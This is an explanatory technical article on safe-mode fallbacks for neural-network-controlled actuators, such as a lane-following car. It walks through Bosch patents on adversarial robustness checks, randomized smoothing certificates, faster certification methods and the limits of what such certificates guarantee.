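# Safe-Mode Fallback for AI-Controlled Actuators When a Robustness Check Fails

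## How an AI controller is put into a safe mode

A safe-mode fallback is a restricted way of operating that a control system switches to when it can no longer rely on the component that normally issues its commands. Trains, lifts and nuclear reactors have had such fallbacks for decades, mostly to guard against mechanical and electrical failure. A neural network that steers a vehicle or moves a robot raises a different problem, because it can produce a badly wrong output even when all the hardware works. Some engineers have therefore proposed a robustness check, which tests during operation whether small changes to the current input would change the network's output. If the check fails, the system restricts the actuator, the device that turns a command into physical action.

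### The control loop

In a car that follows its lane by camera, for example, the camera captures an image of the road ahead many times a second. A neural network assigns each pixel to a class such as road surface, lane marking or vehicle, a task known as semantic segmentation. Ordinary software then finds the lane in the labelled image and computes a steering command, the control signal u. The sign of u gives the direction, and its magnitude |u| gives how far the wheels should turn. A steering motor carries out the command, the car shifts within its lane, and the next image shows the road from the new position.

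The loop runs continuously, so it corrects some errors by itself. If one image produces a wrong command, the car hardly moves before the next image produces a better one. An error that recurs in image after image is not corrected this way, because each wrong command moves the car further off course.

Neural networks are prone to errors caused by small changes in the input. The Lamarr Institute, a German centre for machine-learning research, demonstrated this on a classifier for German traffic signs. An automated search tried successive alterations of a photograph to find one that misled the classifier while changing the image as little as possible. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. For the lane-following car, an adversarial example would be an image that looks normal to a person but in which the network labels a painted line as plain asphalt.

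Safety depends on how far such an error travels around the control loop. Jiao, Liang and colleagues observe that most earlier work on these attacks dealt only with sensing and perception. They also followed the effects through planning and control in a driver-assistance system. Considering the whole loop is more useful for designing a fallback, because a perception error such as a mislabelled patch of sky does no harm unless it affects how the wheels move.

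Before deployment, engineers can look for adversarial examples by altering each image in a stored collection and counting how often the output changes. The count describes the network's behaviour only on that collection, and the image in front of the camera, such as a wet road at dusk, may resemble nothing in it. A check during operation classifies the current image as robust or not robust. It must finish before the steering motor needs its command, and the system needs a response ready in case the image fails.

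### Bosch's scheme, step by step

Mummadi, Metzen and Fischer (2020) give a fairly complete design for both the check and the response in *Method and Device for Improving the Robustness with Respect to "Adversarial Examples"*, US patent 10,824,122, which belongs to the German engineering and car-parts company Bosch. Their procedure can run continuously or at regular intervals while the machine operates. It works as follows when applied to the car.

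1. The camera delivers an image.
2. The network labels the pixels, and the control software derives the control signal u from the labels.
3. The system computes a slightly manipulated version of the same image, chosen to mislead the network.
4. The same network labels the manipulated image, and the same software derives a second control signal, u′.
5. The system compares the size of the difference, |u − u′|, with a preset limit. Above the limit the verdict is "not robust"; otherwise it is "robust".
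6. After a "robust" verdict the actuator receives its commands as usual. After a "not robust" verdict the system goes into a safe mode, for instance by keeping the absolute value of the control signal below a "criticality limit".

The limit in step 5 applies to the gap between two commands and determines whether the check passes, while the criticality limit in step 6 applies to the command that reaches the steering motor. Suppose the true image yields a steering angle of 1.5 degrees to the left and the manipulated image yields 0.5 degrees to the right. If the step 5 limit is 1 degree, the check fails because the gap is 2 degrees. But if the criticality limit is 3 degrees, the command of 1.5 degrees still passes through unchanged. This kind of safe mode affects the car only when the network's output calls for a large movement.

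Step 3 does not require the correct labels, which nobody is in the car to supply. The system takes the labels that the network has just produced and picks one class that an attacker might want to hide, such as lane markings. It gives every lane-marking pixel the label of the nearest pixel of another class, usually road surface, and leaves all other labels unchanged. The resulting target labels show the same road without its lines, as an attacker would want. The system then alters the image in small steps, ten in the patent's example, to push the network's output towards that target while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. For video, the target can instead be the labels from an earlier moment, which imitates an attacker who wants the network to keep labelling a fixed surveillance camera's view as an empty scene.

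Ten rounds of computation for each image is a heavy load for a car's computer. Mummadi, Metzen and Fischer (2021) reduce this load in a related patent, *Method and Device for Improving the Robustness Against "Adversarial Examples"*, by computing a single disturbance that misleads the network on many different images. The system can store this disturbance in advance, so on the road it only has to add the stored pattern to the current image and run the network once more.

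Of the two patents, only the 2021 one claims legal protection for the switch to a safe mode, as part of a method for operating an actuator control system. The 2020 patent describes the switch, but none of its thirteen claims mentions a safe mode.

Mummadi and colleagues describe another trigger for safe mode alongside the robustness check. A second network, trained on a mixture of normal and manipulated images, receives the same camera image as the first and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for the likelihood that the image is an adversarial example. If the number reaches a threshold, the system goes into safe mode. This detector estimates whether someone has already tampered with the image, whereas the robustness check can fail on an unaltered image because it estimates how far tampering would move the command.

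### A safe mode triggered by a smoothed classifier

Bosch and Carnegie Mellon University co-own a later patent, US 12,254,384. *Device and method to improve the robustness against 'adversarial examples'* (Cohen, Schmidt and Kolter, 2025) was granted in March 2025, after the application was published under the same title (Cohen, Schmidt and Kolter, 2021). The application replaces the simulated attack with statistics. A "smoothed" classifier adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent class. The system uses the share of copies in that class to compute a certified radius, the size of input change within which the output stays the same, with a probability that the engineers fix in advance.

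The system compares this radius with a threshold. Cohen and colleagues suggest a threshold that reflects the sensor's noise, which the system could look up from the surrounding temperature or humidity. If the radius is larger than the threshold, the actuator works normally. Otherwise, the control signal puts the actuator into a safe mode. Claim 30 of the application covers this switch.

When the leading class does not lead clearly enough for any guarantee, the procedure abstains and returns an error value, such as a radius of −1. This value fails any check against a positive threshold, so an abstention would also send the actuator into safe mode.

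In the application, engineers also compute the radius for every image in a test set beforehand and keep a summary figure, such as the smallest radius. On the road, the system compares each new image's radius with that figure. An unusually small radius is a sign that the test set did not represent this kind of image well, and the system can treat the classifier as not robust for that reason alone.

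Cohen and colleagues describe the safe mode as briefly as the earlier patent does. They mention a "fail-safe operation mode" that works by "reducing a dynamics of a motion" of the actuator, and they link it to a parameter, "vu", that they never define. For the lane-following car, this could mean that the steering motor turns more slowly or that the car drives more slowly. Neither is the same as a criticality limit, which prevents the car from ever reaching the full steering angle, whereas slower steering only delays it.

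The designs also differ in what they check. Mummadi and colleagues compare commands, so a label change that doesn't affect the steering does not trigger safe mode. But they test only one manipulation, and a network that passes may fail under another. Cohen and colleagues cover every input change up to the certified radius, but they certify only the classification, whether or not the steering depends on it.

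### What the designs leave open

Both texts describe designs, but neither reports a trial on a car, robot or other machine, or gives a figure for how often the check would fail in ordinary use. They provide no evidence that a car in this safe mode is less likely to crash, though they are a good indication of what engineers at Bosch thought worth protecting.

The 2020 patent gives no value for the criticality limit and no method for choosing one. A sensible limit for steering depends heavily on speed, because turning the wheels by 5 degrees is routine in a car park but far exceeds the tyres' grip on a motorway. For a brake, a command of zero means no braking, so limiting the command's magnitude weakens an emergency stop. The patent also lists access control among its possible actuators, but a door that either opens or stays shut has no magnitude to limit. Whoever builds one of these machines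 therefore has to define what "safe" means for it.

It also gives no condition for ending safe mode, and the flow chart stops once the system has entered it. One reading is that the system repeats the check on the next image and returns to normal as soon as the result improves. Near the threshold, the car could then switch between full and limited steering several times a second. If safe mode instead lasts until the end of the trip, the car stays restricted even after a false alarm, meaning a switch to safe mode when the network's command was acceptable.

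The most serious gap is that a limited command can itself be dangerous. A small wrong command can pass under the limit, and a steady error of half a degree will take a car out of its lane if it lasts. The limit can also cut down a large command that was right, so that the fallback alone makes the car leave its lane. For example, a car at 90 km/h (25 m/s) in a bend with a radius of 400 metres needs a sideways acceleration of 25²/400, about 1.6 m/s², to stay in its lane. If the criticality limit allows only 1 m/s², the car runs wide, and with 0.85 metres between its side and the line, it crosses the line in less than two seconds.

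### Limiting, replacing, stopping

Limiting the command is one way to respond to a failed check. It is the simplest, since it needs only a number and a comparison, with no second controller or extra sensor. The drawback is that the network stays in control. The lane-following car still steers by the output of the network that just failed the check, though the limit bounds how badly it can go wrong.

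A system can instead hand the steering motor to a backup controller that is simpler than the network and easier to analyse. In the car, the backup might steer along the last lane shape that passed the check, or follow a stored map. This removes the network's error from the control loop entirely, but the backup needs its own source of information. Replacing the controller changes little if the backup still relies on the same network to locate the lane. The backup also has to be able to take over from whatever position and speed the network left the car in.

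The system can instead stop the machine. A car, for example, brakes to a standstill, ideally outside the traffic lanes. The stable end state is known as a minimal risk condition in standards and regulations for automated vehicles. Stopping removes most of the danger from the car's own movement but creates some for the traffic behind.

Real designs can use these responses in sequence. Bosch's *Virtual Redundancy*, a marketing paper from July 2026, proposes replacing duplicate sensors with AI models that estimate a car's state from existing data. An independent monitor checks the models. When it detects too much uncertainty, or inputs outside the range for which engineers validated the system, control passes to a deterministic fallback, such as a physics-based estimator or a degraded operating mode, and then towards a "Minimal Risk State". These triggers differ from the robustness check in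 the patents, and the paper reports no trial either. However, it specifies what the system should move towards after the fallback, which the 2020 flow chart does not.

The acceptable response depends on whether the machine can safely stop working. Engineers call a machine fail-safe if a failure leaves it in a harmless state, usually at rest. In a train's air brake, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe applies them. A fail-operational machine must keep working after a failure, perhaps with reduced performance, because it can't immediately reach a harmless state. Switching off an aircraft's flight controls in mid-air, for example, would cause an accident.

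The lane-following car belongs to both groups at different moments. It is harmless when stationary, but it cannot stop at once. Braking from 90 km/h at a moderate 3 m/s² takes about eight seconds and just over 100 metres. If the road bends within that distance and no driver takes the wheel, either the network that has just failed its check or a controller that does not depend on that network must steer.

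## Checking the robustness of a network's output while it runs

Every fallback described so far depends on a robustness check finishing in time. A camera that delivers 10 to 20 images a second leaves 50 to 100 milliseconds for each control cycle, including the check. Some checks only look for signs of trouble, so passing them doesn't guarantee that the output is robust. Others guarantee that no input change up to a certain size alters the output.

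### Searching for an input that changes the command

The check in Bosch's 2020 patent searches for a manipulated version of the current image that changes the command. Each step of the search uses the gradient, which gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change brings the network's labels closer to the attacker's target. If x is the image, δ the change made so far and J a cost that measures the distance from the target labels, Mummadi and colleagues update the change by the rule

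δ ← Clip(δ − a · sign(∇J(x + δ))).

Here a is the step size, and Clip shrinks the change whenever it exceeds the permitted size. The loss J has two weighted parts, one for the pixels whose labels the attacker wants to change and one for the pixels whose labels should stay the same. With equal weights, an image that hides the lane markings but scrambles the other labels improves J only a little.

Each step needs a forward pass, which computes the network's output, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, count a backward pass as two forward passes. By that count, ten steps are equivalent to 30 forward passes, and labelling the finished image adds one more.

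If the search finds an image that moves the command by more than the limit, the weakness is real, because the system has computed an actual example of it. A search that finds none proves nothing. Ten steps may be too few, or the dangerous change may shift the lane lines sideways while the search only tried to erase them. Stronger attacks have often broken defences that had held against weaker ones, as Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) recall in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*

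### A second network trained on manipulated images

The detector in the same patent, which rates each camera image between 0 and 1, takes less computation because it needs only one forward pass. Mummadi and colleagues freeze the first network and use the attack search to manipulate each training image with some probability, for instance 50%. They then train the detector to output 1 for manipulated images and 0 for the rest.

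This check comes with no guarantee. The detector has learned only from the manipulations that one search produces, and an attacker who knows about the detector can search for an image that misleads both networks. Carlini and Wagner got past ten published detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017).

The output is also hard to read as a probability. Suppose the detector is well calibrated on its training mixture, where half the images are manipulated, and it outputs 0.9 for an image. If the image came from that mixture, the odds that it is manipulated are 9 to 1. If only one image in 10,000 on the road is manipulated, the same output there corresponds to a probability of about 0.09%.

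### Propagating bounds through the layers

A third check starts from a set of inputs, such as every image that differs from the current one by at most a given amount in each pixel value. It works through the network layer by layer to compute a range that contains every output the network could produce for that set.

For example, a pixel value of 0.5 that may change by up to 0.1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron that computes 2x − 1 turns this into a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the range becomes 0 to 0.2.

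Plain ranges soon grow too wide because they don't account for different neurons depending on the same pixels. If two neurons both output x, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but subtracting the ranges gives −0.2 to 0.2. A zonotope avoids this by representing each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Both neurons are then 0.5 + 0.1β, so their difference is exactly 0.

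ReLU reintroduces some of the slack. When an input range from l to u contains zero, *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces ReLU with a straight line of slope u/(u − l) and adds a new unknown to cover the error. For the range from −0.2 to 0.2, the slope is 0.5 and the enclosure runs from −0.1 to 0.2, although ReLU never outputs a value below 0.

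The guarantee is the strongest of the four. It holds for the current image under every change in the set, with no probability of error. The computation can still reject a robust network, because the accumulated slack may push the range past the limit. It also needs full access to the network's weights. In large image networks, the slack builds up over so many layers that, according to Huang and colleagues, the resulting range takes a lot of computation and is too loose to be useful.

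### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier and needs no access to its weights. Lécuyer and colleagues first derived robustness guarantees from it, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the larger certified radius now in general use. A later patent application by Cohen and colleagues sets out the procedure.

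1. The system adds random noise with standard deviation σ to a few copies of the image, for example three, and takes the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. It classifies n new noisy copies and counts how many, k, fall in the candidate class.
3. It computes p_A, a lower bound on the candidate's true share under noise. This is the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, and it holds with probability at least 1 − α.
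4. It assigns the entire remainder to the runner-up, so p_B = 1 − p_A.
5. If p_A is smaller than p_B, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it computes the certified radius R.
6. If R is larger than a threshold τ, the verdict is "robust".

The copies in step 2 have to be new. If the system measured the candidate's share on the same copies it used to pick the candidate, the share would tend to be too high.

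The formula for R follows from how far a change to the image can shift the votes. If an attacker changes the image by an amount r, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by r, and the old and new clouds still overlap. In the worst case the candidate's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The runner-up's share rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The label is safe until the two shares meet, and solving for r gives

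R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

When p_B = 1 − p_A, the radius simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The bound is tight, meaning no larger radius holds for every classifier with the same two shares.

Suppose σ is 0.25, the system assigns the same class to 990 of 1,000 noisy copies, and the permitted error probability α is 0.1%. The observed share is 0.99, but the true share could be lower, so the lower bound p_A is about 0.976. Φ⁻¹(0.976) is about 1.98, so R is about 0.49.

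This radius measures the change to the whole image as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, where each value ranges from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values. A radius of 0.49 covers a change of 125 brightness levels out of 255 in a single value, or a change of one level in each of about 15,600 values.

If someone has altered the image by less than R, the label is therefore the same one the unaltered image would have received, though it may still be wrong. The guarantee assumes that the system draws new noise for every image and that an attacker cannot predict this noise. It covers only the output of the "smoothed" classifier, which is the majority label over noisy copies of the image. If a car certifies this label but steers by the original network's output, its steering has no guarantee.

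The guarantee applies to each image separately, with a small probability that the random noise makes it invalid. At 20 images a second, the car runs 72,000 checks an hour. With an error probability of 0.1%, p_A could be too high in up to 72 of them on average, though an attacker would still have to exploit one of those images to change the label.

The threshold τ must be on the same scale as R, which measures the length of the whole change across all pixel values. Cohen and colleagues suggest setting τ from the sensor's noise, for example from the standard deviation of the pixel values. If noise changes every value by about one brightness level, the standard deviation is roughly 0.004, and a radius of 0.49 passes easily. But noise of one level on all 150,528 values has a length of about 1.5, three times the radius. Engineers would have to multiply the standard deviation by the square root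 of the number of values, a conversion that the application does not mention. Sensor noise of this size will rarely flip the majority label in practice, because the voting copies already carry noise of about 64 levels on every value, but the formal guarantee does not cover it.

### What fits into a control cycle

The number of copies limits the radius even when the network gives them all the same label. In that case, the lower bound p_A for n copies is α^(1/n), which is always below 1. For σ = 0.25 and an error probability of 0.1%, the largest possible radius is about 0.38 with 100 copies, 0.62 with 1,000 and 0.95 with 100,000. A radius of 1.25 would require about 24 million copies. Engineers can increase the maximum radius by choosing a larger σ, but the added noise makes the images harder to classify.

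Park and colleagues cite a figure of about 110 seconds to certify one image from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, using 100,000 copies on a single RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. That is 1,100 to 2,200 control cycles. At 1.1 milliseconds per copy, about 90 copies fit in a 100-millisecond cycle, which leaves no time for other computation. If all 90 agree, the radius is 0.36.

A safe-mode trigger, however, depends only on whether R exceeds τ, which takes far fewer copies to establish when τ is small. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.14, p_A has to exceed about 0.71. If 46 out of 50 copies agree, this can be concluded with an error probability below 0.1%. Fifty copies would take about 55 milliseconds on the same card if it processes small batches as efficiently as large ones. A rigorous check can therefore fit into the longer of the two cycles if it only has to guarantee robustness to changing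 about 1,300 colour values by one level each.

Ordinary images also have to pass the check. In tests by Zargarbashi and colleagues on ImageNet, with σ = 0.5 and 2,000 copies, smoothing certified 70% of the images at a radius of 0.14 and 55% at 0.5. The rates may be higher for road scenes with fewer classes, but a car with these rates would restrict its steering for 30% of its images at the smaller radius.

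The network usually needs special training too. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that a method both labels correctly and certifies. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. With σ = 0.5, standard smoothing reached 63.4% when the training set included noisy images but only 8.4% with ordinary training, so an off-the-shelf network would fail the check nearly all the time.

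Some networks can be certified without sampling because their design limits how much a change in the input can affect the output. Certifying an output takes one forward pass, and the guarantee is deterministic, but certified accuracy is lower. In the comparison by Zargarbashi and colleagues, the best such network, LipNeXt-2B, has a certified accuracy of 41.2% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, compared with 56.1% for smoothing.

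### Cheaper certificates

Several papers from 2026 describe attempts to keep smoothing while avoiding most of its computation. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, a method by Lin and colleagues, runs the network once on the original image and computes how strongly each internal feature responds to each pixel value. It then treats the features' response to noise as linear, so that Gaussian noise on the image becomes Gaussian scatter in the class scores. A formula converts this scatter into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Drawing 100,000 samples from this distribution takes far less computation than running the network 100,000 times. The method then uses the share of samples in which the candidate class has the highest probability in the usual confidence bound and radius formula.

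Lin and colleagues timed both methods on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and on two small computers, the Jetson Orin Nano and the Raspberry Pi 4.

| Hardware | Network and images | Standard smoothing | Laplace-Bridged Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 9.8 s | 0.7 s |
| A100 | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 123.5 s | 10.8 s |
| Jetson Orin Nano | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 91.8 s | 2.8 s |
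| Jetson Orin Nano | SqueezeNet, CIFAR-10 | 33.3 s | 1.2 s |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | SqueezeNet, CIFAR-10 | 690.9 s | 1.4 s |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | ShuffleNet, CIFAR-10 | 240.2 s | 0.9 s |

The largest speed-up, from 690.9 to 1.4 seconds, is a factor of 494. But a check that takes 0.9 seconds on a small computer lasts 9 to 18 control cycles, during which a car at 90 km/h travels more than 22 metres. The images in that test are also far smaller than those from a car's camera.

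It is doubtful that the result is still a guarantee. Lin and colleagues present it as a guarantee for each individual input, but their confidence bound covers only the random error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution. They prove that the step from Gaussian scatter to that distribution is accurate when the scatter is small, but the algorithm doesn't compute the remaining error or subtract it from p_A. They give no error bound for the straight-line assumption and justify it only for small noise. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28, while the radii they report go up to 1.

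The paper's own results raise a bigger doubt. For ordinarily trained networks on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is 8.4% when smoothing uses 100,000 real noisy copies and 85.4% with Laplace-Bridged Smoothing. With that many real copies, the estimate of p_A is very precise, so a shortage of samples cannot explain the gap. More likely, the Dirichlet distribution does not describe how such a network behaves under this much noise. Until someone resolves this, it is safer to treat the method as a fast estimate than as a certificate.

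A more modest approach is to keep sampling the real network but stop as soon as the result is clear. Voracek published a method of this kind in 2024. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, it took 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, with almost the same certified accuracy as standard smoothing. It keeps the guarantee for each input because it does not rely on an approximation.

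In RRISE, Park and colleagues do the sampling before deployment. They classify 10,000 noisy copies of each training image and record the share assigned to each class. They then train a second network, the surrogate, to predict these shares from the clean image. After deployment, a single pass of the surrogate gives q_A, an estimate of the largest share.

The surrogate can overestimate, so Park and colleagues correct it with conformal calibration. They take M further images, measure how far q_A exceeds the lower bound from real sampling on each, and sort these excesses. The correction δ is the excess at position (M + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up, so only a share γ of images should have a larger excess. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(q_A − δ). If β is the error probability of the sampling, q_A − δ is a lower bound on the true share with probability at least 1 − β − γ.

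Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops only slightly, from 70.9% for standard smoothing with 10,000 copies to 70.3%. Park and colleagues find that after 50,000 to 100,000 checks, the method has saved as many forward passes as the preparation required. A car that checks 20 images a second would reach 100,000 checks in less than an hour and a half.

However, the guarantee now holds on average over images. In the main experiments, β + γ is 25% for both this method and standard smoothing, so the bound may be too high for one image in four. There is no way to tell which images these are, and in the worst case all of them could pass. A smaller γ would make such errors rarer, but it would also make the correction larger and the radii smaller.

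The calibration also assumes that the images seen on the road are exchangeable with the calibration images, which roughly means that both come from the same source in no particular order. Video violates this assumption because successive frames are nearly identical. If the surrogate overestimates on one frame, it will probably do so on the next, and a steering loop can tolerate an isolated error but not one that lasts for seconds.

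The proxy certificate of Zargarbashi and colleagues gives only a yes or no at a fixed radius. It approves an image if the network's class score on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold λ. To set λ, they run the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. Only images that fail the full certificate can be falsely approved, so they pick the lowest λ at which the proxy approves noisy copies of those images rarely enough.

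To cover attacked images as well as clean ones, the calibration must meet a stricter false-approval rate than the one it guarantees. With σ = 0.5 and a guaranteed rate of 5%, the required rate is about 2.7% at a radius of 0.14. At a radius of 0.75 it drops to about 0.08%, which is too low to establish with 500 calibration images. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore list no result for the basic version at that radius, but a variant that draws thousands of noisy copies of each calibration image does reach it.

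At 0.14, the proxy approves 56% of ImageNet images, compared with 70% for full smoothing. Approval takes one forward pass and the label takes a majority vote over 50 noisy copies, so the total is 51 passes instead of 2,000, or about 56 milliseconds at 1.1 milliseconds per pass. The system can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image. This keeps the approval rate of full smoothing but is only 2.4 times faster than it.

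Here too, the guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of future images are approved even though an attack has changed their label. If an attacker alters every image from a camera that takes 20 images a second, this allows an average of one false approval a second. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for uses that can tolerate such errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run a check that takes more computation. The method is therefore poorly suited to steering on the proxy's approval alone.

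### From a class label to a control signal

Smoothing certifies class labels, but a steering motor needs an angle. If the steering software computes that angle, u, from the labels alone, and no image change up to R alters a label, then no such change alters u. Any other input to the calculation, such as the measured speed, needs its own assurance.

In a segmented image, every pixel has its own label and needs its own certificate. To keep the total error probability at 0.1% for a million pixels, the system can allow each pixel an error probability of only one in a billion. All pixels share the same noisy copies, and for 1,000 unanimous copies with σ = 0.25, the stricter limit reduces the largest certified radius only from 0.62 to 0.51. The pixels along the edges of a lane line are a bigger problem, since noise easily changes their labels and the procedure abstains on them. The software then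 has to calculate how much the command could change if those pixels had other labels.

The system can also smooth the command u itself by taking the median over the noisy copies. For any angle t, "u is at most t" is a yes-or-no label, so the bound on vote shares applies to it. If 84% of the noisy copies give a command of at most t, an image change of size σ can reduce that share to 50% but no further, because Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. The median command therefore stays at or below t. By the same argument, it stays at or above the 16th percentile of the original commands.

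With σ = 0.25 and 1,000 noisy copies, the system would sort the resulting commands and send the median to the motor. To allow for sampling error at the 0.1% level, it would set the limits slightly further out, at about the 120th and 880th commands. If these are 1.0 and 1.9 degrees to the left and the median is 1.5 degrees, no image change up to 0.25 can move the median by more than half a degree. The system can compare this half degree with the limit on |u − u′| in Bosch's check.

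Huang and colleagues bound the commands of a visuomotor policy, a network that turns camera images into robot-arm movements, when the camera has shifted slightly on its mount. To avoid propagating bounds through the large image-processing part, they freeze it and measure how far such shifts move its compact output. They then propagate a set of that size through the small network that chooses the movements, and train this network to keep the resulting range of commands narrow.

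Huang and colleagues get the final figure by calibration. They draw a random camera position for each of n trial runs and record the largest change in any command. They then sort these changes from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 199 runs and α = 5%, this is the 190th. In a new run with a random camera position, the probability is at least 95% that the commands stay within this distance of the normal ones. In their manipulation experiments, the training reduced this distance without making the robot worse at its tasks.

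The distance is in the units of the command, as an actuator limit requires. But it is a single number computed before deployment, and it holds on average over runs with random camera shifts rather than for the worst shift. A system could still use it as a margin at run time and trigger safe mode whenever a command within that distance of the current one would be unacceptable.

Another kind of certificate bounds a control policy's overall performance instead of checking individual commands. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) computes such bounds for two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, when an attacker alters the measured state by a limited amount. Policies trained to avoid bad outcomes generally had higher certified performance, especially under larger alterations, although too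 much caution in training lowered it again. Engineers can use such a bound to choose between policies before deployment, but it cannot trigger a safe mode because it does not assess the current input.

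## Failures that a robustness check does not detect

The checks described so far test whether an output stays the same when the input changes slightly, not whether the output is correct. Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothes is crossing the road at night and the car's segmentation network labels her as road surface. The network may well give her the same label in every slightly changed copy of the image. The check then returns a large certified radius and a verdict of "robust", and the car drives on without restriction.

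### Robust but wrong, correct but not robust

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, use an extreme example to separate certified robustness from security. Their classifier ignores its input and always gives the same class a 75% share, so it cannot tell a pedestrian from a lamp post. With σ = 0.25, the smoothing formula still gives every possible image a certified radius of about 0.17. Given enough noisy copies, every image would pass the threshold of 0.14 from the earlier example.

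Ordinary networks also make errors that pass certification. In tests by Zargarbashi and colleagues, smoothing certified 70% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.14, but certified accuracy, which counts only correctly classified images, was 56.1%. If the two figures describe comparable networks, about one in five certified images was misclassified.

The check can also fail when the network's label is correct. Suppose a lane line has almost worn away and the network still labels it correctly, but in only 55% of the noisy copies. With σ = 0.25 the radius is at most 0.03, so the check fails and the system restricts a car that was following its lane. Better training cannot remove all such cases. As a line wears away, "lane marking" eventually stops being the right label, and images close to that point necessarily have a small radius.

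A correct and robust label does not guarantee a correct command either. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) describes this problem in driving models that process images and language and then plan a path. In simulated scenes with a hazard, the planned path ran into it in 58.1% of cases at familiar sites and 65.0% at new ones. In another test, the researchers placed a stationary vehicle in 24 reconstructed road scenes and let the model replan as it approached. The rate of frontal collisions rose from about one run in four to about four in five. Certifying what such a model perceives would not detect this error, because it arises between perception and braking.

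### Changes outside the certified radius

A certificate covers a small total change in pixel values. The radius in the earlier example was 0.49 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Many changes in camera images on the road are far larger than that.

| Change to the image | Length of the change |
|---|---|
| Every value rises by one brightness level out of 255 | 1.5 |
| A white sticker of 10 by 10 pixels appears on a black surface | 17 |
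| The image shifts by one pixel, and neighbouring values typically differ by 5% of the full range | 19 |
| Glare brightens every value by 10% of the full range | 39 |

Cullen and colleagues prove a general form of this mismatch. If a certificate covers changes of total length up to r, and the image has d values, an attack that alters all the values equally is guaranteed to fail only if it changes each one by at most r/√d. For r = 0.49, that limit is 0.0013, or a third of one brightness level. They also point out that such certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts of the image.

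The network has no guarantee beyond the radius but may still be right, and many networks cope with light rain. A check during operation has a harder problem, because the rain is already in the image. The system certifies small changes to the wet scene and never compares it with a dry one. If reflections make the network mistake a wet kerb for a lane line, it can make the same mistake in all the noisy copies.

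A robustness check also does not detect that a minor collision has knocked a camera out of position, since every image and every copy of it is displaced by the same amount. The method of Huang and colleagues allows for camera shifts only within the range that the engineers chose. An attacker's sticker on the road surface also appears in every copy. A network with a fixed list of classes has to assign one of them to an overturned trailer, even if there were none in its training data, and may assign the same wrong class every time.

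### What a certificate is worth

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates do not yet make a system secure. The certified radius is the distance to the nearest image that the network labels differently. Researchers often call this the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is true only if the network has labelled the original image correctly. They can check that in a test set, but a car on the road has no correct label to compare against. If the original label is wrong, the different label may be the correct one. An image that an attacker has already altered can therefore receive a certificate.

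Robustness certificates also create practical dangers. An attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search for an attack. Engineers who read the word "guarantee" may leave out other protection, making the certificate "security theater".

The central point is right, but a certificate still rules out some attacks. An attack shorter than the certified radius cannot have changed the label, so a check with threshold τ rules out successful attacks shorter than τ, apart from the small error probability of the sampling. Cullen and colleagues accept this for an attacker who stays within the radius. However, the radii are very small. A change of length 1 is twice the radius in the example, yet it can be made by shifting fewer than half of the colour values by one brightness level each, which nobody would notice.

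The classifier that ignores its input shows only that a certified label can be wrong. In real networks, certified labels may still be correct often enough for the certificate to be useful. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that manipulated images may tend to have smaller certified radii because they lie near a decision boundary, but they call this a heuristic without theoretical support. A dependable correlation could be enough for a safe mode, but engineers would have to measure it on road images, as they would for any other monitor.

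Cullen and colleagues consider the absence of a certificate the only reliable information a system can currently act on. This fits the Bosch designs fairly well, since the car changes its behaviour only when the certificate is missing or too small. Their objection applies when the certificate is large enough and the network steers without restriction.

How much the certificates help an attacker depends on the attacker's access to them. A car need not reveal its radii, and the paper recommends showing them only to people whom the operator trusts with the model. The warning about false security is a prediction about how people will behave, and the paper supports it mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees. The paper also discusses the opposing view that partial protection is still an improvement. This view seems right for a car with other monitors, but a manufacturer who removes those monitors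 because of the certificate probably makes the car less safe.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs, uncertainty and disagreement

Some monitors check whether an input differs from the training data. Engineers can fit a statistical model to the network's internal features on the training images, and the monitor raises an alarm when that model assigns the current features a low probability. Another method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the training data contained few similar images.

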